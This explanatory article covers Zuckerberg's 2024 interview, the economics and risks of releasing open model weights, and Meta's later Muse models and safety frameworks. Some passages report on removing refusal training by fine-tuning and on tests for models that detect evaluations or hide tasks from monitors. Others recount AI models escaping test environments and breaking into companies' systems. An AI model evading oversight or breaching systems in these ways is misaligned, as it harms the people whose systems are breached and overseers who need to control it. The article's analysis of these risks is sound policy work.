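# Mark Zuckerberg's 2024 Dwarkesh Podcast interview: Llama 3, open weights and energy limits

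## The interview, Llama 3 and what releasing weights means

On 18 April 2024 Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, released Llama 3, the third generation of its large language models. A large language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict how text continues, which lets it answer questions and write prose and computer code. On the same day the Dwarkesh Podcast, a programme of long interviews, released a 78-minute conversation between its host, Dwarkesh Patel, and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive.

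The transcript, which Patel published as *Mark Zuckerberg*, also covers Roman emperors and cattle ranching, but people remember the interview for three of Zuckerberg's claims about AI. He said that a company that spends billions of dollars on a model usually benefits from letting anyone download it. He also said that Meta would not release a model whose harms it could not contain, and that a shortage of energy would limit AI before a shortage of capital did.

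### Llama 3 on the day of release

Meta released two versions that day, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and was still training a third with 405 billion. Each is named for its size. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, a little at a time, to improve the model's predictions. Most people in the field use "parameters" and "weights" interchangeably. A model with more parameters can usually do more, but it costs more to run. Zuckerberg described the 405B as "dense", meaning that it uses every parameter to produce each piece of output.

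Zuckerberg said the 70B scored about 82 on MMLU and the unfinished 405B about 85. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects, and was then a standard benchmark. He also said the 8B was nearly as powerful as the largest Llama 2, a 70-billion-parameter model released the year before. When Patel later called the 8B "better", Zuckerberg corrected him.

Meta released the 405B, the largest Llama 3 model, on 23 July 2024 and presented it in *Introducing Llama 3.1* (2024) as the first openly available model to rival the best closed ones. The *Llama 3.1-405B* page of the research institute Epoch AI supports that claim, ranking the model second of 67 at its release. Newer models have since overtaken the whole Llama 3 family, and the 405B now ranks 169th of 248.

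Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens. A token is the unit in which a model reads and writes text, typically a short word or a piece of a longer one. In its launch post, Meta (2024) reported that this was seven times the data used for Llama 2 and far more than the usual rule, Chinchilla, recommends. The rule, named after a DeepMind model, sets out how to divide a fixed amount of computation between a bigger model and more text. For an 8-billion-parameter model, it suggests roughly 200 billion tokens. Meta used about 75 times that amount and found the model was still improving. Zuckerberg had expected the 70-billion-parameter model to level off, but it was also still improving when training ended. Meta stopped because it wanted the chips for experiments towards Llama 4.

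Training a small model for so long can save money overall for a company with billions of users. The company pays for training once, but it pays for inference, which means running the finished model to produce answers, with every reply. A smaller model makes each reply cheaper, and the savings can exceed the cost of the extra training. Anybody who downloads the model also spends less to run it.

The chips are graphics processing units, or GPUs, which developers use for AI because they carry out many calculations at once. Zuckerberg said Meta had built two training clusters, sets of linked chips that work on one model together, of "22,000 or 24,000" each. Meta's own figure was 24,000. When Patel mentioned 350,000 by the end of the year, Zuckerberg explained that this was "the whole fleet". In an engineering post that March, Meta (2024) had given the same target for Nvidia's H100 chips alone.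 The two clusters together came to about a seventh of the planned fleet. Meta used much of the rest to choose which videos and posts to show people, or to run inference.

Meta owned so many GPUs partly by luck. Around 2022 it had too few to catch up with TikTok in recommending short videos. Zuckerberg ordered enough for that and then doubled the order, because he expected to need the extra GPUs for something he could not yet foresee. At the time, he guessed that would be more content recommendation.

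### Why a social media company wanted general intelligence

Meta had run a research laboratory, Facebook AI Research, for about ten years and used its work to improve existing products. After OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT and the first good image generators appeared, Meta set up a second group to build large models for its apps. At first the company doubted that it needed artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all mental work. It mostly planned social uses, such as helping people talk to creators and helping businesses sell things and support their customers. Zuckerberg gave two reasons why the company changed its mind.

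One was computer code. Meta had not prioritized coding in Llama 2, since few people were going to ask programming questions in WhatsApp. But over the 18 months before the interview, he said, training on code had turned out to make models more rigorous and better at reasoning about other subjects too. So Meta trained Llama 3 on a lot of it.

He cited no experiment for this, and Llama 3 cannot serve as one because Meta changed too much at once. According to the launch post, Llama 3's training set was seven times larger than Llama 2's and included four times more code. If "four times" refers to a quantity rather than a share, code made up a smaller share of the data than before. Meta also credited a later stage of training, in which the model learns from rankings of its answers, with large gains in reasoning and coding. Code may well have helped, but it is unclear how much of the improvement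 it explains.

The other reason was customer service, which Meta had assumed would be a simple use. Customers often don't know exactly what they want or how to ask for it, so an assistant has to work out their goal and plan several steps towards it, rather than just reply to each message in turn. "It really becomes a reasoning problem," Zuckerberg said. If another company solved reasoning while Meta had only a basic chatbot, Meta's product would be "lame" by comparison, so "we've got to solve general intelligence".

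The customer-service case supports a need for better reasoning, which falls well short of general intelligence. The rest of the argument depends on competition, because a company that cannot predict which ability its rivals will turn into a product next has a motive to pursue all of them. Zuckerberg's view of AGI fits this reading, since he described it as a series of added capabilities, including images, memory and the understanding of emotion, with no single threshold. On this account, Meta would have built Llama 3 for its own apps anyway, and giving it away was a separate decision.

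### Open weights, open source and access through an interface

A working model has three parts: an architecture, which specifies the calculation; weights, which are the learned numbers used in it; and a fairly short program that runs them. The weights are the expensive part because they are the result of training. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines an open model as one whose weights are widely available. The developer need not publish anything else and may attach conditions on use. This is what "open weights" means, and what Zuckerberg meant by "open source" on the podcast.

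In its strict sense open source demands more. The Open Source Initiative, the organisation that maintains the standard definition for software, has written one for AI as well. Under it, anyone must be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, to study it, to modify it and to share it, changed or unchanged. To make those freedoms real, the developer must supply three things:

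- the parameters;
- the complete code for training and running the system;
- information about the training data, detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

The data itself may stay private where the developer cannot share it, but a full description may not.

Llama 3 does not meet this standard. Meta said only that its 15 trillion tokens came from publicly available sources, and described filtering and languages in general terms. The licence is another, older obstacle. In *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, the Open Source Initiative objects that Meta restricts who may use the models and for what, which the software definition already ruled out.

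Many people who use these models do not mind getting only the weights. In *Open AI in the Wild*, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) studied r/LocalLLaMA, a large Reddit forum for people who run models on their own machines. They found purists who insist on code and data arguing with pragmatists who are content with weights. One pragmatist called the source of a language model "economically useless", since hardly anyone can afford to repeat the training. That is true for building a model, but the source is still useful for checking one. As Kapoor and colleagues point out, without knowing what the training data was, nobody can trace a model's bias to its origin or tell whether the test questions were in its training text. For the dispute between Patel and Zuckerberg, though, the weights matter most, because whoever has them has the model's abilities.

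The usual alternative to releasing weights is a closed model. Its developer keeps the weights on its own computers, and customers send requests and receive answers through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call on another.

| | Access through an interface | Open weights | Open source AI, strict sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the model runs | On machines the developer controls | On any machine that is large enough | On any machine that is large enough |
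| Training code and data information | Usually withheld | Usually withheld | Required |
| Further training by outsiders | Only if the developer offers it | Yes | Yes |
| Limits on use | The developer can cut a customer off | Licence terms, hard to enforce | None on purpose of use |
| Withdrawal | Possible at any time | Impossible for existing copies | Impossible for existing copies |

### What a downloader can do

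The first benefit of downloading the weights is privacy. The model runs on the user's own hardware, so they don't have to send prompts or documents to anyone else. Kapoor and colleagues single out healthcare and finance, where confidentiality rules can make it hard to share records with an outside company. Lee and colleagues found a forum member who was using a language model in therapy and needed to run it locally for the patients' sake.

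Size limits where a model can run. At the common precision of 16 bits, or two bytes, per weight, the 8B takes up about 16 gigabytes, which a good personal computer can hold, while the 405B takes up about 810. Meta cut the 405B's weights to 8 bits each so that it would fit on a single server, and acknowledged that a model this size is a challenge for the average developer. Whether running a model at home saves money depends on the job. One member of the forum estimated that processing 8 billion tokens had cost $20 in electricity, compared with $400 from the cheapest paid service. Another calculated that an Apple computer would have to run at full capacity for six years to pay for itself against OpenAI's prices. These are anecdotes from enthusiasts, gathered between 2023 and early 2025. Forum members also complained that open models were harder to install and generally less capable.

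People who download the weights can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples to change how it behaves. They do this to adapt a model to a language with few speakers, or to legal drafting or medical notes. Some closed developers sell fine-tuning as a service, but customers can use only the methods the developer offers, on the developer's terms. Anyone who has the weights can try any method, and other people can continue the work. When a member of r/LocalLLaMA published a fine-tuned model called WizardVicunaLM but lacked the means to train larger versions, several others donated computing power and produced them.

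Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, but anyone who downloads a model can also use fine-tuning to remove those refusals. Patel told Zuckerberg that this was the main difficulty with relying on such training for safety, and Zuckerberg replied, "That's true."

Finally, people who download a model can keep it unchanged for as long as they want. Companies with closed models change and retire them. One forum member said that unannounced API changes broke their workflow, and Kapoor and colleagues note that scientists cannot repeat an experiment on a model that its developer has withdrawn.

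### A release cannot be recalled

Nobody, including the developer, can recall weights after their release, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review with contributions from more than 100 experts. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can delete their copies, which deters casual users, but anyone who has already downloaded the weights can keep them and pass them on. Meta had already lost control of the first Llama's weights in early 2023. It offered them only to approved researchers, but within about a week they were circulating on file-sharing networks.

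Repairs are just as hard to impose. When the developer of a closed model discovers a dangerous flaw, it can correct the one version everybody uses, or switch it off. The developer of an open model can publish a better version and hope people adopt it, but by default it cannot see who is still running the old one.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the choice is asymmetric, because a developer can open a closed model later but can never close an open one. Waiting keeps both options available, but everyone who would have used the model loses out in the meantime, so the asymmetry does not show that waiting is better. A closed model could also become impossible to recall if thieves copied its weights. Because release is irreversible, a developer must judge the dangers beforehand, on whatever evidence it has by then. Zuckerberg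 said that Meta would make this judgment release by release, and that he had not committed to publishing everything it built.

Some of the danger decreases with time, since a model ranked second in the world can fall to 169th within two and a half years, but others can also improve the copies they have. Patel asked what would stop a country with plenty of computing power from taking a released Llama and making it much smarter. Zuckerberg agreed that something like this would happen, and said companies had already built new models on Llama 2's design. He thought the architecture limited how far such improvement could go before the next generation arrived, but he did not say where that limit lay. A developer deciding whether to release a model would need at least a rough idea of the limit, because releasing the model also lets others build more capable versions.

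## The business case for releasing weights, and when it fails

Meta cannot take back a model it has released, so it cannot decide later to charge for exclusive access. Patel asked Zuckerberg whether Meta would still release the weights if it had spent $10 billion on a model and its tests had shown the model to be completely safe. "As long as it's helping us then yeah," Zuckerberg said.

He explained what would count as helping over several answers, which together make an argument with four premises:

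1. Meta makes its money from products and shares the infrastructure underneath them. It keeps Instagram's code closed, but it published its server designs, and that saved it billions of dollars.
2. If anyone can work on a model, somebody will find cheaper ways to run it. Meta runs its models for billions of people, so it would gain a lot.
3. Open models protect Meta and other developers from gatekeepers, meaning companies that control a platform and decide what others may build on it.
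4. Rivals have comparable models, so Meta gives little away.

If all four hold, releasing even a model that cost $10 billion can make sense. But they describe Meta's position in April 2024, and Zuckerberg named one change that could reverse the conclusion.

### How much openness would have to save

Zuckerberg expected Meta to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI over time, perhaps a hundred billion or more. He said that if releasing model weights made that spending 10% more efficient, the savings alone would probably justify the release. He offered the 10% as a hypothetical and cited no measurement for it.

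As a hypothetical example, suppose Meta spends $50 billion on computing over some period and openness cuts that by 10%, saving $5 billion. Leaving other benefits aside, releasing the weights pays only if a closed model would have earned Meta less than $5 billion in extra profit over the same period. The $10 billion training cost does not affect this decision, because Meta has spent that money either way. It matters earlier, when Meta decides whether to build such a model.

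The saving also has to come from Meta releasing its weights. Meta's engineers would find some efficiencies on their own, and outsiders working on other companies' open models would find more that Meta could copy. If the release accounts for only three of the ten percentage points, the benefit drops to $1.5 billion, and a fairly modest business selling access would be worth more.

Some evidence suggests that outsiders help. Hobbyists wrote llama.cpp to run the first Llama, and it is now a widely used program for running models on ordinary computers. The savings are hard to estimate, though, because a large improvement in one operation can have little effect on the whole system. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) reports that new code for individual chip operations made them up to 3.95 times as fast, while the full model ran 3% faster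 on one AMD chip. Meta supplied that code itself, so the figures don't measure what outsiders contribute.

### Why a model is not like a server design

Zuckerberg's best precedent for releasing weights was the Open Compute Project, through which Meta published the designs of its servers, network switches and data centers. Many companies could design a server, he said, but the industry standardized on Meta's version. Suppliers built production around it, so volumes rose and prices fell for everyone, including Meta.

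The saving depended on Meta buying physical goods. Each additional customer for the same server helped spread the manufacturers' costs, which lowered the price of the next one. With weights, one company pays for the whole training run. Copying the result costs almost nothing, but more downloads don't make the next training run cheaper. Server designs were also never something Meta might have sold to the public, whereas other companies were already selling access to models in 2024.

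A narrower version of the analogy holds. If enough people use one family of models, chipmakers and programmers will adapt their work to it, which benefits its developer. For a while Llama seemed to be becoming that family. Goldman (2024), in *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama*, reported more than 600 million downloads and quoted Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI as saying that over 90% of the open models then in use derived from Llama. In July 2024, Zuckerberg told investors that open AI models were starting to become an industry standard, as the operating system Linux had.

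Llama did not keep that position. Developers may well have settled on open weights, but not on Meta's. *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) reports that by October 2026 Chinese companies had released more than 20 open-weight models better than any Western one, apart from two American models announced that week.

Abhishek Nagaraj, a professor at Berkeley's business school, told Goldman that Meta's reasons for giving Llama away were "the big puzzle" and "hard to justify" on purely economic grounds. Shweta Khajuria, an analyst at Wolfe Research, disagreed and called the release "a stroke of genius". She argued that it attracted talent and that thousands of outside developers had helped Meta catch up with its rivals much sooner. But Meta was also planning to spend up to $40 billion on capital projects in 2024, so it is hard to tell how much the outside developers contributed.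 Neither Nagaraj nor Khajuria estimated how much profit Meta had given up, which would settle their disagreement.

### Gatekeepers

Zuckerberg's dislike of gatekeepers came from the phone business, where Meta reaches its users through Apple and Google. Both companies take a share of the money, but he was more upset that Apple had repeatedly blocked features Meta wanted to launch. He thought a handful of companies with closed models might gain the same power over anyone building on AI.

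This is a good reason for Meta to build its own model but a weaker reason to release one, since a closed Llama would have protected Meta's apps just as well. Zuckerberg nearly separated the two points himself when he said that independence made it worth building a model, and then turned to what other developers would want from an open one.

Releasing weights can still help Meta indirectly. Patrick Wendell, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, told Goldman that Zuckerberg wanted to stop one or two companies from controlling all access to AI, and that giving the technology away kept anyone from gaining a monopoly. Release can also help keep open development thriving, so that Meta could build on somebody else's models if its own fell behind. The many strong Chinese models now provide much of that protection whether or not Meta releases anything.

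### When the model is the product

Zuckerberg said the economics of releasing a model would become "trickier" if the model became "more of the product itself". Releasing it would then turn Meta's own product into a commodity, something customers can get from many suppliers at a low price. In April 2024 he did not think that had happened. He expected Meta's work on its apps to set them apart even if everyone had the same model underneath.

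However, Zuckerberg already treated cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon as customers. They rent out computing power and could charge their own clients to use Llama. He wanted a share of that revenue and said this was why the licence included a limit on the largest companies. Meta had struck deals with nearly all the major clouds for Llama 2, though he did not know how significant the income would be.

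The limit served this purpose imprecisely. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed separate permission whether or not they planned to resell the model, while a hosting business with a few large clients needed none. Goldman described the limit as mainly a way to deter Meta's big competitors. It may have served both purposes.

Many investors expected Meta to start charging properly eventually. Zuckerberg compared them to Romans before the emperor Augustus, who he said had understood peace as a short rest before the next attack. In his telling, Augustus imagined a lasting peace in which an economy could benefit everyone. Zuckerberg said investors likewise saw openness as "the temporary time" between proprietary periods, because they could not see how it might be a permanent way of doing business.

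### From Llama to Muse

For the next year Meta mostly did what Zuckerberg had said it would. When it released the 405B model in July 2024, he published an open letter arguing that open models were the path forward. Goldman quotes the letter's central commercial claim, that releasing Llama "doesn't undercut our revenue" the way it would for closed developers. Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, also with open weights. In a second interview with Patel that month, Zuckerberg said open models were on course to become the most widely used, and that many good ones now came from other companies.

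Zuckerberg was more guarded in his July 2025 letter on "personal superintelligence". He still wanted to share the benefits widely, but he expected new safety problems and wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open. Meta was also starting to rebuild its AI work under a new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs. The group released its first model, Muse Spark, as a closed model on 8 April 2026.

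On 10 August 2026 Zuckerberg published another letter, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. He wrote that the company still strongly supported open models and, now that the new labs were "up and running", would "resume releasing some open source models soon". By saying "some", he promised less than he had in 2024. His wording also suggests that the reorganization had caused the gap in releases, although he did not say so directly.

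The first of these models was Muse Glimmer, which has 30 billion parameters. Meta made it by distillation, which means training it to imitate a larger model, Muse Spark.

Muse Spark Open followed on 15 October. It has 816 billion parameters but uses 42 billion of them, about 5%, for each token, so it needs far less calculation than a dense model of the same size. Meta showed it running on two linked Apple desktop computers. It is a version of Muse Spark 1.2, released in August, with extra safety training because people who downloaded it would run it without the safeguards in Meta's own services.

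| Model | Date | Weights | Main commercial terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | Open | Free below 700 million monthly users |
| Llama 4 | April 2025 | Open | Free below 700 million monthly users |
| Muse Spark | April 2026 | Closed | Access through Meta |
| Muse Glimmer | August 2026 | Open | Free under Apache 2.0, a standard permissive licence |
| Muse Wonder | 12 October 2026 | Closed | Access through Meta, partly by subscription |
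| Muse Spark Open | 15 October 2026 | Open | Free for many developers; large resellers need an agreement |

Accounts of the reseller clause differ. Riley (2026), in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work*, puts the threshold at $20 million in gross revenue over 12 months for companies that sell the model as a hosted service. Lambert puts it at $20 million a month across a company's whole business, or $240 million a year. Large cloud providers far exceed both figures, but a hosting start-up with revenue of $100 million a year would need Meta's agreement under Riley's account and not under Lambert's. Both versions fit the purpose Zuckerberg described in 2024 better than the old user limit did, because they are based on company revenue.

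The licence also requires products to carry a "Built with Muse Spark Open" label, and Riley reports that Meta forbids military and critical infrastructure uses. The terms cover the model's outputs too, which Lambert thinks makes it legally unclear whether developers can safely train other models on them. He expects many people to ignore the licence and Meta to pursue only flagrant violations.

Three days before releasing Muse Spark Open, Meta launched two stronger models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, and kept both closed. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) calls them "our most capable models". Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, then said the company would generally keep the weights of its strongest models to itself for reasons of "both safety and capabilities", according to *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed* (Constantin, 2026). Unless Meta has made an exception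 since October, its strongest model is still closed in December 2026.

Constantin points out that Zuckerberg had said nearly the opposite five weeks earlier, when he called it "quite dangerous" for rivals to train more advanced models and not release them. The two statements may be compatible, since Meta did release Muse Wonder to the public, though without its weights. But in 2024 Zuckerberg wanted developers to be free of companies that control the APIs, and developers who use Muse Wonder depend on Meta in the same way.

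### Does the exception explain the change?

Zuckerberg's exception fits much of this record. Meta now offers its best models to outside developers through an API and to subscribers of its coding tool, Muse Code. In his August letter, he also described an auction in which people would pay for additional computing power. Once Meta charges for access, open weights can reduce its revenue, because any hosting company could offer the same model for less.

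The release terms also fit a commercial motive. Meta put almost no conditions on its smallest Muse model, asked large resellers of the middle one for an agreement and kept the strongest to itself. Concern about misuse could also lead Meta to restrict stronger models more, but it would not explain the reseller clause, since a payment to Meta from the company hosting a model does not make the model less dangerous.

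The timing is a problem because Meta closed Muse Spark in April 2026, four months before it launched Muse Code. Meta may have been keeping its options open for a business it already planned, or it may have had other reasons.

Meta may have come to value being ahead more. In 2024 Zuckerberg said that releasing Llama gave away no "crazy advantage" when competitive models already existed. In August 2026 he wrote that even a two-month lead was "incredibly valuable". Releasing Muse Spark Open gives up little by either standard, since Lambert ranks it behind the Chinese open models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, which had come out in July and August.

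Muse Wonder is a harder case. Lambert places it behind only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 on traditional benchmarks and about level with models from OpenAI and Google. Rivals therefore have comparable models, which was Zuckerberg's reason in 2024 for thinking Meta would lose little by releasing weights. The 405B was in a similar position in July 2024, when Meta released it. Goldman reported that it matched or beat the best closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic on several benchmarks. The two models' standing among rivals cannot explain why Meta treated them differently.

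Safety might explain why Meta has not released Muse Wonder's weights. The model can do far more than the 405B could, so it could do more harm in the wrong hands. Wang named safety first, and Zuckerberg had always said that Meta would withhold a model it could not release responsibly. Wang's other reason, "capabilities", could refer to dangerous abilities, but he had already mentioned safety, so he may well have meant abilities that Meta did not want to give to competitors.

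The reorganization explains a pause at most, since Wang announced his policy after the new labs were running. European law is an even weaker explanation. Constantin notes that the EU's AI Act exempts free and open models from some paperwork, but not those that pose "systemic risk", whatever their licence. The law therefore gives Meta little reason to open its strongest models, but no reason to close them.

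The commercial exception probably explains much of this, because it accounts for both the closed flagship and the charge on resellers. A company worried only about safety would have closed Muse Wonder too. But Meta has not said that the model became the product. The investors Zuckerberg compared to Romans expected openness to end altogether. Meta did close its best models, as they expected, but it still gives away models that are a step behind.

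## Catastrophic misuse and the safety conditions for withholding a model

Zuckerberg's other reason for withholding a model was safety. He told Patel that Meta would not release a model if it saw "some qualitative change in what the thing is capable of" and felt that releasing it would be irresponsible. When Patel asked for an example, Zuckerberg said this was hard to answer in the abstract. He said any product can behave badly, and that this was acceptable as long as Meta could mitigate it. His test was therefore whether a model showed bad behaviour that Meta could not mitigate.

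Zuckerberg was thinking of social media, where Meta had sorted harmful behaviour into 18 or 19 categories and built AI systems to catch it. But Meta runs those networks, so it can spot new kinds of abuse and respond to them. It doesn't run the copies of Llama that other people download, and only the mitigations in the weights go with those copies. Meta might therefore be able to mitigate a behaviour in a closed model but not in an open one.

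### The fine-tuning objection

Patel objected that refusal training is often superficial and that users can fine-tune it away. He thought the models of 2024 were very far from enabling catastrophic misuse, and compared them to Google search. But he imagined showing a later model a Petri dish and having it explain why a smallpox sample had not grown. Even if Meta had trained that model to refuse, somebody could fine-tune it to help.

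Zuckerberg agreed. He expected that most people would use the model as released, but that some people acting in bad faith would "strip out all the bad stuff". Research has since confirmed that users can remove an open model's safeguards by training it further.

Removable safeguards can still prevent many everyday harms if most users leave them in place. They protect much less against a biological weapon, because one capable group is enough to cause the harm. If a model could give the help in Patel's example, refusal training would therefore fail Zuckerberg's own test, and Meta would have to withhold the weights or find a mitigation that users could not remove. In his answers to Patel, Zuckerberg mentioned two possible mitigations, stronger defences in the rest of the world and leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model.

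### The balance-of-power argument

Zuckerberg said that concentrating AI could be as dangerous as spreading it. He stayed up at night worrying about an untrustworthy government or company with much stronger AI than anyone else. In an open letter that July, which Time quotes, he added that governments and large institutions would have more computing power than the people they needed to stop. Together his statements make this argument:

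1. Anyone whose AI is far stronger than everyone else's can do great harm, and that could be someone untrustworthy.
2. An attacker with weaker AI is less likely to succeed against a defender with stronger AI.
3. If everyone has similar models, defenders will be stronger in practice because they have more computing power.
4. Releasing weights gives everyone similar models.

He concluded that good open models were probably the best protection against one institution getting too far ahead.

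Hamza Tariq Chaudhry, a policy specialist at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, disputed the third premise. He told Time that "not all 'large actors' are benevolent" and that authoritarian states would probably use models like Llama to hold on to power. In that case, the attacker has more computing power. Chaudhry, who comes from Pakistan, also said that AI-powered cyberattacks and disinformation were a much greater danger to countries with young institutions and few resources. Defenders in those countries may have no advantage in computing power.

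The fourth premise is also weaker than it looks, because releasing weights gives everybody a minimum capability without limiting what anyone can build on top of it. A government could download the best open model, improve it with its own chips and keep the result secret. Zuckerberg answered part of this objection in his July 2024 letter, arguing that China could steal closed models anyway because most technology companies' security was too weak to stop it. Andrea Miotti, the director of the campaign group Control AI, replied that Zuckerberg's solution was "to just give it to them for free".

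Wide access doesn't always require open weights, either. In the letter Meta published in August 2026, Zuckerberg proposed to give billions of people "personal superintelligence", mostly through Meta's own products. Meta can cut off a customer who uses a product to attack others. But it could also cut off people who have done nothing wrong, by its own choice or on a government's orders, and Zuckerberg wanted to prevent this kind of power. The balance-of-power argument therefore favours open weights most clearly when people can't trust the developer or a government with power over it.

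### Computer security

Zuckerberg based the argument on computer security, where it fits best. He asked Patel to imagine a hacker who could travel back one or two years knowing every security hole found since. The hacker could break into almost anything, and Zuckerberg thought a very intelligent AI might have a similar advantage. He said open source software was part of society's protection, because many people look for weaknesses in it and banks, hospitals and governments can all install the improvements.

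However, finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until someone fixes it. Zuckerberg's second premise compares the attacker's AI with the defender's, but a defender with excellent AI can still lose if people take months to check and install the fixes it writes.

Zuckerberg's own example was Hugging Face, the hosting site. He wrote in August 2026 that it had relied on widely available open models to patch vulnerabilities while handling an incident. *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* (Osmonbekov, 2026) recounts how two OpenAI models escaped a test environment that summer and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Open models seem to have helped a defender there, though only after the break-in.

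When a company releases weights, attackers and defenders get them on the same day. In his August letter, Zuckerberg proposed that AI companies give the government unfinished versions of new models, along with engineers, so that it could repair critical systems early. This may well be a good idea, but the protection would come from giving defenders the model before its public release. He also wanted to avoid delaying public releases, so the defenders' head start might be short. In the longer run, he expects AI to make most of the world's code verifiably secure, which would largely settle this case in his favour.

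### Biological weapons and missing knowledge

Patel asked what would happen if bioweapons weren't like computer security. Zuckerberg replied, "I don't know that everything in the world is like that." He thought it made sense that the people most worried about AI focused on biology.

There are good reasons to doubt the analogy. A software company can send a fix to millions of machines in a day. Miotti pointed out that a virus can kill within days, while getting a treatment to people can take years. Better AI could shorten the search for a vaccine, but people would still have to test it, manufacture it and give it to patients, so a defender with much stronger AI than the attacker could still be too late.

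As another mitigation for biology, Zuckerberg suggested trying "to not train certain knowledge into the model". This might survive release better than training the model to refuse. An attacker can remove a refusal by fine-tuning, but would have to find any missing information before training the model on it.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some of them on data with text about biological threats filtered out. They then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on up to 300 million tokens of such text for up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with earlier protections added after training. The researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied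 with the question, for example through a search tool.

This is encouraging evidence that one kind of mitigation can remain effective after a release, but the models were small. Muse Spark Open has more than 100 times as many parameters, and a more capable model may infer some of the information filtered out of its training data. Filtering would also help less in Patel's example, because explaining why a sample didn't grow takes a lot of ordinary laboratory biology, which a developer would want to keep for honest scientists. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) lists data filtering among the protections for Muse Spark but doesn't specify how much knowledge the filtering removes.

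By August 2026 Zuckerberg put less weight on the model itself. He wrote that biological and chemical risk called for "additional humility", because there were few precedents to show how likely an attack was. He wanted AI companies to keep reducing the risk in their models, but he also asked governments to control the production and distribution of harmful materials, which he expected to be easier than controlling knowledge, and to speed up the approval of new treatments. Both measures would work even if an attacker had removed a model's safeguards.

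His reasons for calm are less convincing. He argued that people had been able to make harmful compounds for decades and had rarely caused a significant problem, perhaps because there was little money in it. But few people had the skill then, and Patel worried that AI would supply it. Zuckerberg also said that if harmful examples began to appear, "we should adjust our strategy". A company with a closed model can do that, but after an open release, Meta could only change its next model, and the people causing the harm would still have the old one.

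### Deception and loss of control

Patel also asked what Zuckerberg would do if a model in training lied because it thought nobody would notice. Zuckerberg said he mostly saw hallucination, meaning false statements made without intent to mislead, and wondered how one would tell the two apart. He was more worried about people using AI to spread misinformation. Meta uses its own AI to fight them, and he thought it was winning, even against governments that interfere in elections. This was a fair description of a problem Meta already had, but it didn't answer Patel's question about Meta's own model.

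Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, revised in April 2026, has since added "loss of control" to the catastrophic risks the company tests for. It defines this as people losing the ability to direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system that could have a large effect on the world, with no feasible way of regaining that ability. Meta checks whether a model can recognise a safety test and change its behaviour to pass, and whether it can carry out a hidden second task without a monitor noticing. The example pass marks for models that reach certain levels of ability are lenient. A model needs only 40% on MASK, a test of honesty under pressure, and may score as high as 50% on a test of misaligned behaviour, where lower is better.

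In a July 2026 evaluation report, Meta (2026) put Muse Spark 1.1 in its lowest risk band for loss of control. In early August, Meta confirmed that a Muse Spark model had broken into another company's systems during a cybersecurity test. Gold (2026) reports that Irregular, which ran the test, had mistakenly left the model connected to the internet. Irregular said the model had not escaped from a closed environment or done anything sophisticated. A letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and questioned Meta's containment, its detection of unusual behaviour and its rules for loosening safeguards during tests.

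The incident doesn't show that the July rating was wrong, since the testers had asked the model to hack and there is no sign that it deceived anyone. But Meta's oversight was weak, because it learned of the breach from Irregular. Katie Moussouris, the founder of the security company Luta Security, told Osmonbekov she was surprised that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had not been monitoring such tests in real time. Meta can monitor the tests it arranges, but it can't monitor a model running on somebody else's computer.

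Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, raised the incident when he responded to Zuckerberg's August letter. He asked why Meta thought that it "or anyone" could control something far more capable than today's models (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*). He wants governments to arrange a pause in advanced AI development. His objection is more fundamental than Chaudhry's because it challenges the balance-of-power argument's assumption that people control the AI they hold. If they don't, giving it to more people won't balance power. Zuckerberg answers that many AI agents with different aims would check one another, and that billions of people would not adopt agents they couldn't trust. But people could trust an agent for years before it did something they couldn't undo.

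### Meta's written limits

In the 2024 interview, Patel asked which specific change would stop a release. Zuckerberg didn't name one, but he expected Meta to eventually sort possible harms into "more of a taxonomy". A month after the interview, Meta signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary promises by AI companies. Meta published its first written thresholds in the Frontier AI Framework in February 2025 and replaced that framework with the Advanced AI Scaling Framework in April 2026.

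Both versions start from catastrophic outcomes, such as people with little skill obtaining a known biological weapon. Meta describes "threat scenarios" that could lead to each outcome, then tests how much a model would help someone carry them out.

| | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate risk | Release | Deploy |
| High: the test | The model gives significant help towards a threat scenario | Deployment could "substantially contribute" to a scenario |
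| High: what follows | Do not release; reduce the risk to moderate | Deploy only with safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower |
| Critical: the test | The model would "uniquely enable" a scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk | Further development could substantially contribute to a scenario, or deployment would uniquely enable one and Meta cannot mitigate the risk |
| Critical: what follows | Stop development until adequate mitigations exist | Continue development only if the risk is acceptable |
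| Who decides on release | A leadership team | The chief AI officer or the director of alignment and risk |

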